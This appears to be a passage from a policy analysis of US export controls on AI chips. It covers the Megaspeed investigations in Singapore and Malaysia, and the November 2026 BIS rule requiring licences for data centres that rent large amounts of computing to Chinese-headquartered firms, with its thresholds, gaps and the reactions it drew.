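An honest audit could answer part of this by matching each chip's serial number against Nvidia's sales records. Counting machines would be less convincing, given the allegation in the New York case that conspirators showed inspectors dummy machines. A hardware audit cannot show who used the chips over the network or for what.

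The Entity List listing came about 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for acting late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China during a trade truce. If so, trade policy delayed the listing, and better evidence would not have sped it up.

### What Malaysia and Singapore did

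Neither country enforces US export controls as such. Both have investigated or prosecuted cases under their own laws, mainly those against fraud and false declarations, so an act can break US law without being an offence in either country.

Singapore brought the first charges in February 2025, when it accused three men of fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would receive servers. In November 2026 it charged another executive, a Chinese national, over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. At eight chips per server, that would be more than 7,000 chips.

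Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Police questioned the former chief executive and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), but the investigation of the company continues. Wong also said that Singapore did not want companies to use the country as a "conduit" around American controls.

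The two governments disagree about how well they have cooperated. The American statement describes a joint inspection in June 2025. Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts that year. Both accounts can be true, since American prosecutors often keep evidence to themselves while they build a case. But Singapore could hardly prove that a declaration was false without knowing where the servers ended up.

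Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Importing them requires no permit, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The trade ministry therefore has no licence records of which chips came in and has to ask customs to compare imports with exports. It began doing so for Megaspeed's local affiliate, Speedmatrix, which had imported its own servers.

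The government's first public response to the Megaspeed reports was confused. On 10 November the trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry denied ever clearing the company and said its visits to the data centres were routine. A deputy minister then told parliament that Malaysia would review whether anyone had re-exported chips and whether they did so lawfully (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

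Malaysia's government has good reason to keep American suppliers happy, but also to avoid driving out the Chinese customers who fill perhaps half of the country's data centres. Data centres accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit, or 43.9%, of all the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled by mid-November while lenders waited to see what Washington would do.

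The permit rule avoids that conflict because it applies only to hardware. Shipping a server from Johor to Shenzhen without a permit breaks Malaysian law, but a Chinese company can rent the same server, train a model on it and download the weights without a Malaysian permit. Until November 2026, the American rules generally allowed this too.

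## The November 2026 rule on remote access and linked data centres

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will give Chinese-headquartered firms a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, and sites networked into one system count together. BIS bases the licence requirement on who will use the chips remotely, but it still doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export.

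The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, so it took effect at once, and BIS may revise it after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. The rule's "advanced SI semiconductors" are the chips in 3A090. The name is different because BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of AI under Executive Order 14434.

BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The Treasury Secretary had criticised the Commerce Department over Megaspeed the week before.

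### The licence for data centres

The requirement is in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A company that exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip or computer needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the item will go into a data centre that provides "direct or indirect access" to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The requirement applies only if the access is for a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

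The Country Group D:5 test applies to the customer, and the data centre can be anywhere ("wherever located", in BIS's phrase). A centre in Osaka or Frankfurt can trigger the requirement just as one in Johor can. Some early reports got this wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that the restrictions apply to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. Chips bound for those countries already needed a licence, so on that reading this part of the rule would have added almost nothing.

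BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of existing ones, referring to the headquarters rule for chips that Chinese companies buy through foreign subsidiaries. But BIS will review applications under the new control case by case, while a Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data centre in Germany faces a presumption of denial. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting a large cluster abroad than of owning one. This difference is defensible because the owner of a rented cluster can cut off the customer's access.

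The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer it when somebody ignores obvious facts or avoids learning them. A server maker that sells 5,000 accelerators to a small Malaysian company with one Chinese customer can't protect itself by not asking. A supplier is probably safe if it asks, gets a plausible lie and has no reason to doubt the answer. The word "indirect" means that a Chinese developer can't avoid the control simply by renting through a Singaporean reseller.

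The duty continues after delivery. If a Malaysian bank buys 1,000 H100s for its own use and later decides to rent them to a developer in Shenzhen, it has to get a licence first. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a holder that took no part in the original export.

Under the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, a foreign product with only a small share of controlled US content can be exempt from the regulations. But under the new BIS control, Morrison Foerster explain, a covered US-origin item remains covered inside a foreign machine, however small its share of the machine's value.

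### How much computing 12 million TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. A group of 757 comes to 11,984,824, and one more takes the total over the limit.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100, H200 or H800 | 15,832 | 757 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | About 40,000 | About 300 |
| Rubin | About 140,000 | About 85 |

The Blackwell figure is based on the chip's 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A 72-chip rack has a TPP of 2.88 million, so four racks total 11.52 million, which is within the limit, and a fifth would exceed it. The Rubin figure is based on Nvidia's figure of 35 petaflops per chip for 4-bit training. One Rubin rack therefore has a TPP of about 10 million, and a second would put a customer well over the limit.

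DeepSeek's training cluster of 2,048 H800s would have needed a licence under this rule, since its total of 32.4 million TPP is 2.7 times the limit. But DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, and 757 chips could supply those in 3,683 hours, or about five months. A patient Chinese developer can therefore still train a model of that size on rented chips with nobody needing a licence under § 744.24. (The estimate assumes that each chip works as fast in the smaller cluster. It might work slightly faster, because smaller clusters usually waste less time on communication.)

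The threshold is a much more serious obstacle to training a leading model. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the 2025 weights control began, would take 757 H100s more than ten years at 40% utilisation. Newer chips do not help, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. But training methods are improving, so the model that a developer can train with 12 million TPP will get better every year unless BIS lowers the threshold.

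The limit would also have covered the largest rentals that newspapers uncovered in 2025 and 2026. The 32 Blackwell racks in Jakarta total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia would total more than 100 times the threshold.

BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them, and 757 H100s are most useful for running them. At about 1,850 tokens per second per chip, the speed DeepSeek has reported for its own H800 service, they could produce 1.4 million tokens per second. That is enough to serve 70,000 people at once at 20 tokens per second each, so a Chinese company could run a respectable overseas chatbot without exceeding the rule's limit.

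TPP is a rate, so the test measures the computing power a customer has at one moment, not how long the customer keeps it. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, but one that rents 700 for three years does not, even though it gets more than 50 times as much computation in total.

### When two sites count as one

BIS counts access across "linked data centers" together to prevent developers from staying under the limit by spreading their chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that a digital network connection is enough to link sites if it lets them pool their resources, spread work among themselves and keep copies of data as if they were one system.

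In 2022 BIS measured the links on a chip in gigabytes per second, but it dropped that measurement in 2023. Its legal test is now whether a network makes several sites work as one. According to Morrison Foerster, the definition has no minimum speed, so a line far too slow for ordinary data parallelism might still count as linking two sites.

Large cloud companies normally build their services the way the definition describes, so that work can move to another site when one fails or is busy. Suppose one of them has ten linked sites in several countries and rents 100 H100s at each to Chinese firms. Each site provides about 1.6 million TPP, but the total is 15.8 million, so the company needs a licence for further chips that will support the service.

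Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. This might mean giving those customers chips on a separate network at each site, with no way to move work between sites. An operator could then perhaps count each site separately and stay under the limit without losing customers. The rule would still have some effect, because the customer would have ten small clusters that it couldn't easily use as one.

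The rule is less clear about how to count several customers at the same site. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s also come to 15.8 million TPP. The rule's opening summary refers to computing supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed places, which suggests a combined total, while its explanation of § 744.24 refers to "an entity". The word "aggregate" in the threshold supports the combined total, and a cautious operator will use that total. But ten start-ups with 100 chips each pose much less risk than one company with 1,000, so this seems a good subject for a public comment.

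### Splitting the work between unconnected providers

The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, not to the total that one customer may rent worldwide. A Shenzhen developer could rent 757 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, say in Japan, Germany and Canada, without any provider exceeding the limit. That would give it 2,271 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. At DeepSeek's pace per chip, and with no loss of efficiency from splitting the work, those chips would complete the same training in 51 days.

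There would be some loss, because the three clusters could work together on one model only with a low-communication method such as DiLoCo. A model with V3's 671 billion weights takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending that once every 10,000 seconds, as in the earlier DiLoCo example, needs an average of 1.1 gigabits per second, which an ordinary leased line can carry. The largest published run of this kind had 72 billion weights, so nobody outside the big laboratories knows how well the method would work for a model of V3's size. A developer could avoid the loss by using the clusters for separate jobs, such as three different models.

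Exchanging weights could arguably make the three sites "linked", because a network connects them, they share a workload and each holds a copy of the same model. The providers could answer that they have not networked anything, since each simply has a customer with an internet connection, and none can move work to another's building or knows that the others are involved. BIS seems to have written the definition with one operator's sites in mind, and it doesn't make clear whether a link made by the customer counts.

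Even if the sites count as linked, a provider needs a licence only if it knows this. It sees only a customer sending out about a terabyte every three hours, which could be a backup. BIS could address this by counting everything each customer rents across all providers, but providers would then depend on customers to declare honestly what they rent elsewhere.

### Recommender systems, and services that already exist

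BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. It reasoned that online shops and social media companies do not pose the same threat to national security when they use chips this way. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the exemption covers access used exclusively for such systems and comes with reporting requirements.

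Exclusive use is a hard condition to meet for a company like ByteDance, which needs accelerators for both TikTok's recommendations and language models. It would have to keep the two on separate clusters, or at least be able to show which chips were used for each. The same H100 can rank videos and train a chatbot, and the data centre's operator may not be able to tell which it is doing. If a customer switches an exempt cluster to language models, the provisions on changes of use apply.

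Data centres that gave covered firms more than the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". The deadline is tight because operators must hold the licence by then, and the EAR allow up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application.

The 90-day period is for existing services. Shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions. Johnson reported incorrectly that the 90 days apply to companies with pending chip sales.

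### The five countries

A second new requirement depends only on where the chips are going. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

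The 12 million TPP threshold does not apply to this requirement. A Malaysian university that orders one eight-chip server needs a licence unless an exception applies, even if it has never had a Chinese user.

Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor there has to wait for BIS to approve each purchase. BIS presumably trusts American owners more because it can punish them more easily. The exemption also gives them a commercial advantage, which governments in the region may understandably notice first.

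The exemption does not extend to § 744.24. An American company still needs a licence if it will rent more than the threshold to Chinese firms. Some examples show how the two requirements combine:

| What the supplier ships | Data-centre licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| Two GB200 racks to a Malaysian cloud company with only local customers | No | Yes |
| 5,000 H100s to an American company in Johor with no Chinese customers | No | No, if the exporter reports |
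| The same chips, with 1,000 for a Shenzhen developer | Yes | No, if the exporter reports |
| 1,000 H100s to a Japanese company in Osaka, for a Shenzhen developer | Yes | No |
| The same chips, solely for a Shenzhen retailer's recommendations | No, with reports | No |
| 500 H100s to the Osaka company, for a Shenzhen developer | No | No |

BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Import restrictions could affect anything a country sells to the United States, not just chips.

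#### Chips that foundries make for foreign designers

The rule also changes the presumption that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090, which foundries and packaging companies have had to apply since January 2025. They now have fewer ways to overcome it when the chip's designer, or in some cases the designer's parent company, is in a place to which exports of advanced chips need a licence. BIS wants to see which companies from these places are using factories in third countries. Its concern is reasonable, because TSMC made Ascend dies for Huawei through another customer. But exports to the five countries now need a licence too, so a foundry may ask an honest chip designer in Singapore for much more evidence than before.

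### What the rule does about weights trained abroad

Now that 4E091 is gone, no general US control applies to model weights that a Chinese firm trains in Malaysia and takes home. The November rule restricts the chips used for training, so a firm that stays under 12 million TPP can still train any model and download the weights.

If a provider supplies more than that without a required licence, BIS can punish the provider and stop its future shipments. The weights are harder to control because the foreign direct product rule for weights lost its effect along with 4E091. Weights that a Chinese company trains in Johor therefore appear to be outside the EAR, even if somebody broke the rules to produce them. BIS could still put the Chinese company on the Entity List.

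But BIS could attach conditions on weights to the licences it grants, as it already does for H200-class chips that go to cloud companies in China. Because it reviews § 744.24 applications case by case, it could approve a large rental on condition that the provider reports which models the customer trains, or that the weights are not moved. The second condition would make the rental pointless for most customers.

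A non-Chinese company might also do the training. If a Singaporean firm trains a model to order for a client in Shenzhen, the computing is arguably "for" the client, and the rule's reference to indirect access supports that reading. But if the firm trains a model for its own business and sells a copy to Shenzhen a year later, its chip supplier probably could not have known that it would. The 2025 rule would have covered that sale if the model was large and closed.

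### Whether BIS had the authority

For years BIS held that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, so many people concluded that the agency needed a new law to regulate such rentals. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a perceived gap in the agency's powers, which helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House in January. The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but Congress has not enacted it. Opponents of the November rule can therefore argue that BIS has given itself a power that Congress is still debating.

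BIS's best reply is that the rule regulates the movement and use of hardware, which is within the agency's powers. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* takes a middle view, that the rule "materially narrows" the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

The strength of the reply depends on what has happened to the chip. For decades BIS has refused licences because of an item's intended use, so its authority over a new shipment looks solid. Its authority over a change of use is more debatable, since the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner and only who sends it work changes. The EAR help BIS here by defining an in-country transfer to include a change of end use. BIS's case is weakest for a service that existed before 19 November, because nothing changes. That may be why BIS threatens those operators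 with restrictions on future exports.

This legal route also leaves a gap in the United States. If a Shenzhen firm rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia, no chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad, so § 744.24 does not seem to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips, and says the bill in Congress is aimed at computing hosted in the United States. The November rule hasn't made that bill redundant. A firm that can no longer rent in Johor might look to American providers, though those providers would have their own reasons to be careful.

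### Rentals before November 2026

Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese firms remotely. If BIS thinks an old rental already needed a licence, the operator may face penalties for that rental as well as future restrictions.

According to Wiley Rein, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing such access before this rule. Operators can also cite BIS's May 2026 guidance on "bona fide" data centres, though Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* notes that the guidance protected only data centres whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR.

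The headquarters rule has long required a licence for chips "for" a Chinese-headquartered entity. If a provider bought a whole cluster to one Chinese tenant's specification and leased it to that tenant for the life of the hardware, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant all along. That argument would be weak against an ordinary cloud company with hundreds of customers, but stronger for the Jakarta racks if INF Tech effectively ordered them.

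### Compliance and enforcement

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must now carry out "robust due diligence", including checks on direct and indirect ownership by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. A company's ultimate parent can be hard to find. A building's operator may not own the chips inside it or know who uses them, and its tenant may sublet to others. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call in Malaysia for clearer guidance and support for companies facing the licensing requirements.

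This will be hardest on small providers, though the threshold spares them the full burden for small customers. At $2 per chip-hour, 757 H100s cost about $13 million a year, and a provider that earns that much from one customer can afford to find out who owns that customer. The five-country requirement is harder to defend on these grounds because it applies even to a single server.

Enforcement will be difficult because inspecting the hardware does not show who uses it. BIS would have to rely on contracts, payments and account records, which the provider keeps in another country. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about enforcement capacity, compliance costs and the choice of countries.

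The choice of countries matters less than it may seem, because § 744.24 also covers data centres in Japan and Germany. Two things help BIS's capacity to enforce the rule. First, large rentals involve large payments, which leave records. ByteDance's planned system, for example, would cost about $630 million a year at the same price per chip. Second, most providers want more Nvidia chips next year, so the threat of being denied them may deter violations more than a fine would. That threat is weaker for a provider with old chips and no plans to expand.

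ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentions a Senate bill that would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Location tracking would help against diversion but not against hidden rentals, because a rented chip stays at the location its owner declared.

### Responses up to early December 2026

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step" in keeping chips out of the wrong hands, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

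Beijing objected the day after BIS released the rule. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law on dealings between other countries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry went further and promised unspecified countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The timing was awkward for both governments because President Trump left on the day of the release for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

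Singapore reacted mildly. Two of its ministries said they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

Malaysia had more at stake and took longer to settle on a position. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). He was also asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on services to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had heard officially from the United States (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia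 seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). The rule took effect on 19 November, regardless of whether the projects had been notified.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. He could have meant that Chinese companies may still build data centres in Malaysia with Chinese chips, which the rule does not prevent. He could also have meant that non-American owners of Nvidia hardware can disregard the rule, which would be risky advice because the licence requirement applies to whoever holds the chips.

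Investors quickly saw the rule as a threat. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data-centre business, fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November (EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026)). Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year, and Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the projects at risk are those that depend on Chinese demand for AI. Several days before BIS released the rule, bankers had already told Teoh of stalled financing, so the rule isn't the only cause of the slowdown.
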